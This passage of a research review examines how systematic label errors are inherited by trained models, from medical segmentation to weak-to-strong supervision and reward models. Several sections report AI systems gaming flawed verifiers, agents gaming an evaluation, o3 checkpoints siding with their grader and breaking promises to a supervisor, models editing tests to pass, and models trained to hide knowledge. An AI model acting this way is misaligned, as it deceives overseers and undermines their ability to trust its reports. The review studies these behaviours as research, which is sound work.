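Vorontsov and Kadoury call this result surprising and do not explain it. A possible explanation, which is an inference that they did not test, is that the two halves of a tumour look much alike, so a network that classifies a pixel mainly by its surroundings cannot easily distinguish the half to leave out. About half of the tumour pixels in its training data are labelled "tumour", and if it cannot distinguish the halves, it minimises a Dice loss by outlining the whole tumour. This gives a Dice score of 0.67 against the cropped labels, while selecting half of the tumour pixels at random gives 0.5. A constant shift is easier to copy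 because the edge of the label is always at the same distance from the visible edge. A network that can distinguish left from right would still lower its loss by reproducing the crop, so a different network might inherit more of the error.

The random rectangles are harder to interpret. Vorontsov and Kadoury write that all three kinds of cropping removed half of the tumour on average. But if they drew the rectangles' sides uniformly from the ranges they give, the large rectangles covered on average 56% of the box around the tumour and the others only 25%. The harmless error would then have been smaller as well as less consistent.

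A more serious problem is that the experiments generated most errors afresh on each pass through the training data. The network therefore received many differently warped outlines of the same tumour, and the random errors could average out within a single image. Annotators usually outline a scan once, so a real dataset contains one fixed error per image, which a network can memorise.

Only one of their tests kept the errors fixed throughout training. Before training, they replaced the outlines of a percentage of the scans with outlines from other scans. This harmed the network far more than discarding those scans, even though the errors had no consistent direction. The test does not show how much of the harm came from keeping the errors fixed, because an outline from another patient is also much further from the truth than a warped one. Warping each outline once and keeping the result would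 have been a better comparison.

A study of heart ultrasound comes closer to that. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) altered the outlines of heart structures in a random subset of the training images. They apparently did this only once, since they went on to find and replace individual wrong labels. In the random condition, the errors could affect any structure. In the systematic condition, they always left the same chamber incomplete, always shrank the outlines, or always merged the heart muscle into the chamber beside it. Random errors had little effect on a standard network. Systematic errors did more damage except, again, for incomplete outlines, which did little harm even when they always affected the same chamber.

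The standard network tolerated systematic errors in up to half of the images. This roughly matches the majority rule for ideal models, since correct outlines are in the majority until that point. Automatic repair had a similar limit. Islam and colleagues replaced suspicious labels with the network's own recent predictions and compared the results with the original outlines. Repair raised the Dice score of shrunken outlines from 0.52 to 0.87 when 12.5% of the images had the error, but only to 0.54 when 50% did. The dataset has only 500 images, with a tenth of them for testing, so small differences between conditions are uncertain.

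### Outlines that are too large or too small

Drawing outlines too wide or too narrow, as in the hospital example, is a more realistic annotator error than shifting them by a constant amount. Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa (2019), in *Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation*, simulated both width errors on brain scans from 285 patients. They enlarged or shrank each training outline by a random number of pixel rings and scored the network against the original outlines.

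They reported precision and recall as well as Dice. Precision is the share of the predicted tumour that is tumour, and recall is the share of the real tumour that the network finds. Recall divided by precision gives the predicted size as a fraction of the true size, which shows whether the prediction is too large or too small. The last column below gives this ratio for the strongest errors. It is approximate because it is calculated from their average recall and precision.

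| Training outlines | Dice | Precision | Recall | Predicted size / true size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.872 | 0.902 | 0.863 | 0.96 |
| Enlarged | 0.853 | 0.816 | 0.912 | 1.12 |
| Shrunk | 0.836 | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.82 |

Compared with training on the original outlines, the network's predictions became about 17% larger when it was trained on oversized outlines and 15% smaller when it was trained on undersized ones. Dice fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, so these errors would have been hard to detect from Dice alone. When each outline was equally likely to be too large or too small, Dice fell only from 0.872 to 0.868, and precision and recall barely changed.

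The sizes of the changes in the network's predictions also fit the majority rule. At the strongest setting, the random draw adds at least one ring to about 65% of the outlines and at least two to about 37%, so an ideal model would include the first ring but not the second. In the example tumour that Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa show, adding one ring increases the area by 15% and removing one reduces it by 14%. Both figures are close to the changes in the network's predictions.

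They also compared the network with a simulated model that reproduces the altered outlines perfectly. The network's Dice was about 6% higher for enlarged or shrunken outlines and 8% higher for mixed ones. This is weaker evidence of resistance to bias than it seems, because the simulated model repeats every random draw, including the outlines with three or four extra rings, while a network learns something closer to the typical outline. Larger predictions also happened to recover some tumour that the network had missed after training on the original outlines, as the rise in recall shows.

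Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa then tried to cancel the bias by putting an opposite one into the loss. They replaced Dice with a more general score,

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is Dice, and a smaller β gives more weight to precision, which discourages large outlines. For outlines enlarged by the three strongest settings, β = 0.2 raised Dice by about 1.5%, but with the original outlines, lowering β reduced Dice. The method therefore helps only if developers know that their outlines are too large, and they need some accurate outlines to choose β.

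### Biased outlines are learned early

Many methods for handling wrong labels rely on networks' tendency to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual mistakes. Developers can stop training early, or use the network's early predictions to correct the labels. But a labeller's habit, such as drawing boundaries too wide, is also a shared pattern, so the network may learn it early too.

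Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations*, trained a network on enlarged outlines and tracked its prediction for one pixel just outside the true boundary. The predicted probability that this pixel belonged to the object rose quickly during training and reached 99.95%. The prediction was not reliably correct even early in training, and the network's confidence did not help identify which labels were wrong. This example covers only one pixel, but their larger comparison shows the same weakness.

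In that comparison, they moved the boundaries of training outlines in many small random steps, mostly outwards in one condition and mostly inwards in another. In a third, they enlarged or shrank outlines at random. They tested several existing methods, including early-learning regularisation (ELR), which discourages a network from drifting from its early predictions. Their own method, Spatial Correction, first trains a network on the biased outlines. It then measures how far the predicted boundaries lie from the true ones in a few accurately labelled images, moves the boundaries in the training set back by that distance, and retrains. The table gives average Dice scores multiplied by 100.

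| Error in the training outlines | Skin lesions, ELR | Skin lesions, Spatial Correction | Brain tumours, ELR | Brain tumours, Spatial Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly too large | 72.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 77.8 |
| Mostly too small | 50.2 | 76.0 | 52.4 | 72.7 |
| Mixed | 77.4 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 72.9 |

The gap between the two methods is small when the errors are mixed and large when they lean in one direction. Yao and colleagues also gave the competing methods the accurately labelled images as training data, so Spatial Correction's advantage comes from using those images to measure the bias. One competitor that used them to estimate the share of wrong pixels came within about a point of Spatial Correction on the shrunken brain tumour outlines, but did much worse on most of the other biased outlines.

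In theory, a few accurately outlined images are enough if the boundary error is the same everywhere. Yao and colleagues report that the method still worked with only one, but they tested this with mixed errors, where there is little bias to measure. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many images a hospital would need if its outlines were consistently too wide.

### Biased labels for toxic comments

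Text has no boundary to move, so researchers have to create label errors in another way. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, used models as imperfect annotators. They trained nine networks to imitate the human toxicity ratings in Civil Comments, a collection of almost two million online comments, and stopped before the networks had fully learned the task. Networks stopped early tend to exaggerate links in the data between toxicity and mentions of particular groups. The researchers used the average of the nine predictions as the biased label.

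The training set contained 878,620 comments with these synthetic labels (95%) and 46,232 with the human ones (5%). Nanda and colleagues compared five ways of using them:

- training on the human labels only,
- training on everything without distinguishing the two kinds,
- giving the network a separate output for each kind,
- telling the network which kind of label each comment has,
- correcting the loss with estimated error rates.

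They also took each of the last four models and trained it further on the human labels alone.

Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Training on the 5% of human labels alone gave about the same AUC (94.2–94.3%) as training on all the labels without distinguishing between them. Separate outputs raised it to 94.7%. Further training on the human labels brought all four methods to about 94.9%.

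The cleaner labels did much less to reduce bias against identity groups. Nanda and colleagues compared harmless comments that mention an identity group with harmless comments that don't. An unbiased model would score the comment that mentions a group as more toxic half of the time. Every model did so 67.7–68.2% of the time, and the model trained only on human labels was the least biased, by a slight margin. The synthetic labels therefore added very little to the bias that human labels produced on their own. The "clean" labels were less biased but not unbiased, so training on more of them could not be expected to remove the bias.

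The loss correction also assumed that 5% of harmless comments and 40% of toxic ones had the wrong label, whichever group they mentioned, so it could not represent errors that affect some groups more than others. The results depended on the quality of the synthetic labels. When Nanda and colleagues trained better raters, which agreed with the human labels 95.5% of the time instead of 95%, the benefit of further training on human labels shrank from 0.6 points of AUC to 0.1.

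Khan and Misri (2026) compare random and systematic errors in text more directly in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They trained a model to sort messages, for example by which department should handle them, and changed 20% of its 2,818 training labels. Spreading the wrong labels randomly across all the other options reduced accuracy by 3.4 points, from 86.9%. Always replacing the correct label with the one the model already tended to confuse it with reduced accuracy by 7.4 points. Random errors had a comparable effect only when they affected 40% of the labels, which reduced accuracy by 8.7 points.

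Each of these results comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also point out that their consistent errors differ from the scattered ones in two ways, because they all go to one option and that option is easily confused with the right one. A run that sent each class's errors to a fixed but arbitrary option would have separated the two effects. They repeated the comparison three times with a much simpler classifier based on word and letter frequencies. With 20% of the labels wrong, it lost 6.9 points from scattered errors and 10.1 from consistent ones. With 40% wrong, it lost 19.5 and 35.1 points. The steep increase for consistent errors fits the majority rule, since a single wrong option with 40% of the labels is close to outnumbering the right one.

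Natural mistakes may lie between the two kinds. Khan and Misri had a second language model label the test messages. In 33 cases, it chose a different option from the original one. In 16 of these, it chose the easily confused option, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

### Errors in the rewards of language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes accepted answers more likely. The verifier's verdicts serve as labels. The share of wrong labels is fixed in an ordinary dataset, but here it depends on the answers the model writes.

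Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, put known errors into a verifier for sums of decimal numbers. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Consistently rejecting right answers in a certain format also mostly slowed it, because the models learned to use another format. Consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. According to figures in Gupta and Joshi's review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier. A verifier that accepted every answer containing "Certainly" held it at 64.3%, and one that accepted every answer containing "python" reduced it to 0.6%. The models trained with the "Certainly" verifier mostly continued to calculate correctly and added the word, while those trained with the "python" verifier wrote something like computer code and made up its output.

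The direction of an error mattered here as well. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, the models' accuracy levelled off early. When it accepted errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate. Using a correct verifier for one training step in ten largely fixed the "Certainly" problem, but the "python" problem required one step in two. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from 58 studies of such errors that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

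But random errors are not always harmless. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a dataset of supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems. Earlier researchers had trained models on it with surprisingly good results, but at least 16% of the answers were right. After Zhu and Kang removed those, training on the rest gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on correct answers. Training on random numbers as answers was worse still, leaving the model less accurate than before training. Random errors can average out only while enough correct labels remain, and here there were almost none.

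Zhu and Kang also tested real annotation errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy. They did not separate random mistakes from systematic ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the annotators' shared habits.

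## Whether a capable model can outgrow its supervisors' errors

In most of the experiments so far, a model learned its task mainly from the labels. With large language models, developers first *pretrain* the model to predict text from an enormous collection, then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples. Even before fine-tuning, the model may be better than whoever labels the examples at telling true statements from false ones, or sound code from faulty code.

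Because of this head start, a model might not simply inherit its labels' errors. If it already represents the difference between toxic and harmless comments, the labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction the developers want it to make, and labels that are right 85% of the time may be enough for that. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes this as eliciting knowledge already in a strong model.

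The opposing argument is that a model fits the labels better by predicting what its supervisor would say, including any mistakes, than by giving the right answer. A very capable model may also be very good at predicting those mistakes.

A simplified calculation shows when each side would be right. Suppose a learner looks for the shortest complete description of its labels, counting both the rule and a list of exceptions to it, and 10% of the yes-or-no labels are wrong in a predictable way. The rule "give the true answer" then needs about 0.47 bits per label to record the exceptions. The rule "say what the supervisor would say" has no exceptions, but we assume it takes 1,000 more bits to state than the truthful rule. The truthful rule and its exceptions are shorter in total up to about 2,100 labels, after which the imitating rule is shorter. If only 1% of labels are wrong, the switch comes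 at about 12,400 labels. Neural networks do not minimise description length exactly, but the calculation suggests that they are more likely to imitate a supervisor's mistakes when there are many labels and the mistakes are simple to describe.

### Weak models as supervisors

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to know how people might supervise future models whose work they cannot check. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on its answers. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find the best performance they could expect, the strong ceiling. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

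PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

It is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if the student does as well as it would have with correct labels.

One of their experiments used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor, which labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a simple classifier that used features from DINO, a network pretrained on images without any labels. It reached 60.7% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so its PGR was 4.1 / 7.1 = 0.58. The student's error rate was 39.3%, less than a tenth below AlexNet's 43.4%, so a PGR of 0.58 does not mean that it avoided 58% of AlexNet's errors. With a stronger DINO network, the student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so PGR fell to 0.42 although accuracy rose.

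The main experiments used language models related to GPT-4. Almost every student outperformed its supervisor, but how much of the gap it recovered depended on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor are close in size | PGR falls |
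| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little benefit |

Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helps only where the student's own answers tend to be better than the labels, and smaller students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also trained a series of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before. This helped in chess, but it brought only small gains on the language datasets and none on the preference task.

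### How far students copy mistakes

A student model can outperform its supervisor and still copy many of its mistakes. If the student agrees with the supervisor on more questions than the supervisor gets right, the two must share some wrong answers. Burns and colleagues often found agreement this high after ordinary fine-tuning. Shared errors don't prove copying, however, because some questions are hard for both models.

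How accuracy changes during training is better evidence. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language datasets and 5 on the preference task, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from theory and experiments that long training makes a student overfit to weak supervision. In segmentation, by contrast, networks learned to draw enlarged outlines early in training, probably because that error is easier to learn than a small language model's mistakes.

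Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit them. This is evidence against inheritance, but only for the kind of mistakes small language models make. Burns and colleagues therefore ran three more tests in which they controlled the errors.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained linear classifiers on a larger model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's answers. It barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels with some flipped at random, at the same error rate as the supervisor, the student was much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to the answers of a supervisor that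 used 300 features. The student came close to that supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed most of the random error but kept the systematic error, as the theory for ideal models predicts.

The second test kept the error rate constant on each language dataset and changed which labels were wrong. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes, and often did not learn random errors at all.

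The third test made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding its opinion to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

Burns and colleagues point out that human mistakes may resemble those in the third test more than those in the main experiments. Language models learn from human writing, so they are trained much more to predict people than to predict small language models. The main results may also be too favourable because the pretraining text probably contained human answers to similar questions. The AlexNet experiment does not have this problem because DINO was trained without labels.

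### Which errors a student can leave behind

Later theory explains why the kind of error matters so much. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a bound that Charikar and colleagues introduced in 2024:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is how much the student still disagrees with its supervisor's labels after training, and ε is a correction that is zero in the ideal case. In the ideal case for squared error, the student can represent the truth and any mixture of two rules it can represent, and training finds its closest possible match to the labels. Any part of the labels it can't match must then be error.

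A student model can be more accurate than its supervisor and still inherit all of its bias. If a supervisor overestimates every hippocampus by 300 mm³ and also makes unpredictable errors with a standard deviation of 100 mm³, its expected squared error is 300² + 100² = 100,000. A student that estimates volume from the scan can reproduce the constant excess but not the unpredictable errors. Its expected squared error is then 10,000 against the supervisor's labels and 90,000 against the true volumes.

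The Bregman paper criticises such analyses for assuming that the student can represent the truth, because this does not explain why a larger student is usually needed. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) offers several explanations based on simple models. A supervisor may have overfitted its training data, and a student with stronger constraints can correct for this. The student's constraints may also suit the task better than the supervisor's. In the third model, the student learns the easy features of the task from its supervisor and the hard ones from pretraining, which is a mathematical version of the argument that labels only identify the task.

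If only reproducible errors matter, a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Suppose a second supervisor has no constant excess but has scatter with a standard deviation of 400 mm³. Its squared error is 160,000, which is larger than the first supervisor's, yet a student with enough labels could remove nearly all of it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that when a student learns from several supervisors, weighting them by their raw errors, regardless of which errors the student can reproduce, can be worse than the best weighting by an arbitrarily large factor.

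*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests the same question with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the language tasks. It attributes the student's gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the student and supervisor are right about different things. It also finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A strong supervisor may therefore give fewer wrong labels, but a larger share of them could be mistakes the student also tends to make.

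Imbalanced data can add another systematic error. A supervisor trained on few examples of a minority group may rely on a feature that predicts the answer only for the majority. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of this case. In the model, the misleading feature is guaranteed to cause no more error in the student than in the supervisor if the minority makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data and of the data the supervisor labels. Developers who collect the two sets separately can't assume that the shares match.

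The highest reported PGR comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026. Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods for two small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours, costing about $18,000. Anthropic adds in a technical account that the agents sometimes gamed the evaluation in ways the researchers had not expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. A PGR near 1 is therefore possible on a particular dataset, but the result does not show that a method works in general.

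### Learning without labels

If labels only elicit an ability the model already has, the model might not need them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. In one task, five annotators were right only 60% of the time. A model using the algorithm's labels reached 80%, the same as with correct labels, and did much better than one prompted with the annotators' labels.

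The same paper constructs a case where the method fails. The "better" of two poems was always the one containing the word "sun", a preference no model could guess from a request to judge quality. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) adds that if the most prominent pattern in the data is something other than truth, the algorithm may find that pattern instead. Labels are therefore still needed wherever their definition is a choice. A model may know a great deal about the hippocampus, but it cannot tell from this alone whether a particular hospital counts the strip of white matter near the tail as part of it.

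### Reporting the truth or simulating the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the choice between truth and imitation as a general problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. But some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the system must represent the tampering in some form, even though people watching the video couldn't see it.

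The developers therefore add a component, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The *direct translator* converts the system's own picture of events into human terms. It says that the diamond is gone.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. It says that the diamond is safe.

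If every training answer is correct, both reporters fit the training data perfectly, and it is unclear which one training would produce. If people make any systematic mistake, the human simulator fits better because it can copy the mistake. Correct labels were enough in the classification formulas, but here they may still produce the wrong reporter because they cover only cases that people can judge.

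Christiano and colleagues consider label errors the easier part of the problem to solve. They suggest penalising an answer only if a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, and training another AI to point out how the person might be mistaken. Learning from fewer examples would also help, because if 10,000 answers were enough to train the model, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would probably leave no errors to copy. They look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, so they do not estimate how often real models become human simulators.

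### Models trained to make systematic errors

A model that gives wrong answers may still represent the right ones internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the question contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, the model accepted a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models from 8 language models and 12 datasets.

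They then trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that use the model's internal activity, to predict the correct answers in Alice's contexts. These probes should have failed in Bob's contexts if the model kept no separate record of the truth there, but the best type recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. Its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

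Probes in the middle layers usually matched the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched the output the model was about to produce. Results also varied by dataset, and the same type of probe recovered only 40% of the gap on science questions.

Half of these models' fine-tuning rewarded correct answers, which encouraged them to distinguish the truth from the error. If every annotator of a dataset makes the same mistake, the affected examples have no correct labels, so a model trained on them lacks this advantage. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a systematic error and still keep the correct answer, but it doesn't show that this would happen if the model were trained only on the error. The probes also need some labels that are known to be correct.

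Other methods work from the model's text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to recover the fact was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue. Here too, the researchers had put the knowledge into the models themselves.

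### From preference labels to reward models

Developers often supervise chatbots with human preference labels. People compare two answers and choose the better one, developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Mallen and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues, write that AI assistants tend to agree with users' misconceptions, probably because they rely too heavily on human feedback.

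The usual formula for a reward model shows how such a bias passes through it. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose that 60% of the time, people choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that doesn't. A reward model that fits these choices gives agreement a bonus of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Suppose also that people can barely tell which answer is correct, and choose the correct one only 55% of the time when both agree with the user equally. Correctness then gets a bonus of just 0.20, so a false answer that agrees with the user gets a higher reward than a true one that doesn't.

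The next stage can amplify the bias. Developers commonly penalise the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour, with a penalty of strength β. Under the best solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. If the chatbot first chose the two equally good answers equally often, it will choose the agreeable one 60% of the time when β = 1, which matches the raters, and 98% of the time when β = 0.1. A decision threshold had a similar effect on the two groups of patients, turning a moderate difference in the labels into an extreme one in the model's decisions.

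There is little sign that pretraining protects reward models from such errors. Burns and colleagues' students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting preferences. The "correct" labels in that experiment were people's choices, so a student with a PGR of 1 would have learned to predict those choices, including any preference for agreement, as well as a model trained on them directly.

### Learning who gives the reward

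A chatbot can learn to prefer agreement without having an internal model of the people who rewarded it. It may instead learn to work out what its grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

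They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the share of programs in the first style, the measure is

grader gap = R(grader prefers it, users do not) − R(users prefer it, grader does not)

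A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over users' preference. The two preferences must conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might treat it as evidence of what users like and adopt the style to please them. In other pairs of copies, the grader's preference conflicts with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

The researchers applied this method to four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority.

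Another test, this one of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The model could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Belief taught by the documents | Early version breaks promise | Late version breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

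The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

These models had learned something about the source of their rewards as well as the behaviour that earned them. The late version followed preferences that the researchers had made up. A model like this might therefore repeat a mistake that it predicts its grader would make, even if the mistake never occurred in training. Inheriting label errors, by contrast, requires the errors to be in the training data and predictable from the input.

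The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was weaker and less certain on two of the four main tests. The researchers considered whether later versions were just better at learning from the documents and concluded that this did not explain the change. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

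Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found more direct evidence that a faulty grader causes this behaviour. It trained two models on programming tasks with a grader that accepted any solution that passed its tests, and both models learned to edit the tests. The average grader gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise fits Redwood's impression that the training affected Kimi K2.5 less deeply.

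## Testing for inherited bias with a second set of labels

The reward-seeking experiments compared copies of a model that had learned opposite beliefs about their grader. A similar comparison can show whether a model inherits a bias from its labels. Researchers label the same examples under two definitions, train one model on each set of labels, and check whether the models differ in the same way as the labels. They don't need to know which labels are correct, so the test also works on datasets whose errors arose naturally.

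Suppose annotators outline the hippocampus twice on each of the hospital's scans. Under definition A they follow its visible edge, and under definition B they also include a rim of surrounding tissue. The outlines average 3,000 mm³ under A and 3,600 mm³ under B. The procedure is:

1. Set some patients aside for testing.
2. Train model A on the other patients' scans with labels A, and model B on the same scans with labels B, keeping the network and all settings the same.
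3. Repeat both with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.
4. On the test scans, compare the two sets of labels, each model with its own labels and with the other set, the two models with each other, and repeated runs of the same model.

The invented scores below show two possible results.

| Comparison on the test scans | Model B inherits the rim | Model B does not inherit it |
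|---|---|---|
| Labels A with labels B (Dice) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Model A with labels A (Dice) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Model A with labels B (Dice) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Model B with labels B (Dice) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Model B with labels A (Dice) | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Model A with model B (Dice) | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Two runs of model A (Dice) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Mean volume, labels B minus labels A | 600 mm³ | 600 mm³ |
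| Mean volume, model B minus model A | 580 mm³ | 10 mm³ |

If model B inherits the rim, the two models differ about as much as the two sets of labels do, and each model agrees best with its own training labels. If model B does not inherit the rim, the models differ no more than two runs of the same model, and model B agrees better with labels A than with its own training labels. That could happen if the network had already learned to outline the hippocampus from other data and training on the new labels barely changed its outlines.

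Volumes also give a rough measure of how much of the difference the models inherited:

inherited share = (mean of model B − mean of model A) / (mean of labels B − mean of labels A)

This fraction is 580/600 = 0.97 in one case and 10/600 = 0.02 in the other. Values in between are possible, for example when a model learns only the innermost part of an irregular rim.

### Controls and limits

Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much two models differ when their labels are identical. Without these repeats, a Dice score of 0.89 between model A and model B is hard to interpret, because two runs of an unstable network on the same labels might also score 0.89.

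A model's score against its own labels is weak evidence of whether it inherited their bias. Model B might score higher on this measure just because its structure is larger, since the same small boundary error lowers Dice less on a larger structure. Scoring both models against labels A alone is no better, because it favours the model whose output is closer to those labels. On the putamen, changing the reference labels reverses the ranking of the models.

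The volumes are a necessary control because Dice doesn't show which of two segmentations is larger. Model B could also reach 0.89 against model A by leaving out part of the hippocampus. A stricter check is to compare the models only on the disputed voxels, those inside labels B but outside labels A. If model B includes most of them and model A includes few, the models disagree in the same places as the annotators.

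The test still does not show which definition is right. Write the labels for input *x* as

- labels A = f(x) + c(x) + a(x)
- labels B = f(x) + c(x) + b(x)

where f(x) is the true value, c(x) is the systematic error that both sets share, and a(x) and b(x) are the errors peculiar to each. Ideal models reproduce all of these terms, so they differ by b(x) − a(x). The truth and the shared error cancel out. If the real hippocampus averaged 2,700 mm³, both definitions would be too large, and the table would look exactly the same.

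If a third, independent reference has errors that average to zero, the mean difference between model A and that reference is c(x) + a(x), the whole of model A's bias. For tumours, a pathologist's measurements of the removed tissue can serve as this reference. A third annotator trained by the same instructor would be unsuitable because that annotator probably shares c(x).

Researchers have used the two-definition design on brain scans of newborns to compare real and synthetic training images. Other studies use only parts of the design, which limits what they can establish.

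### Health costs and health needs

The two definitions can also use different quantities as proxies for the same thing. US health systems use commercial programs to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs are supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of them in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), and it had learned to predict the cost of patients' care instead.

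The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital's system automatically identified patients for extra care if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%.

The reason was that the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Across the whole sample, Black patients cost more on average ($8,442 a year, against $7,540 for White patients), but they also had more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20). Dividing average cost by average number of illnesses gives about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients.

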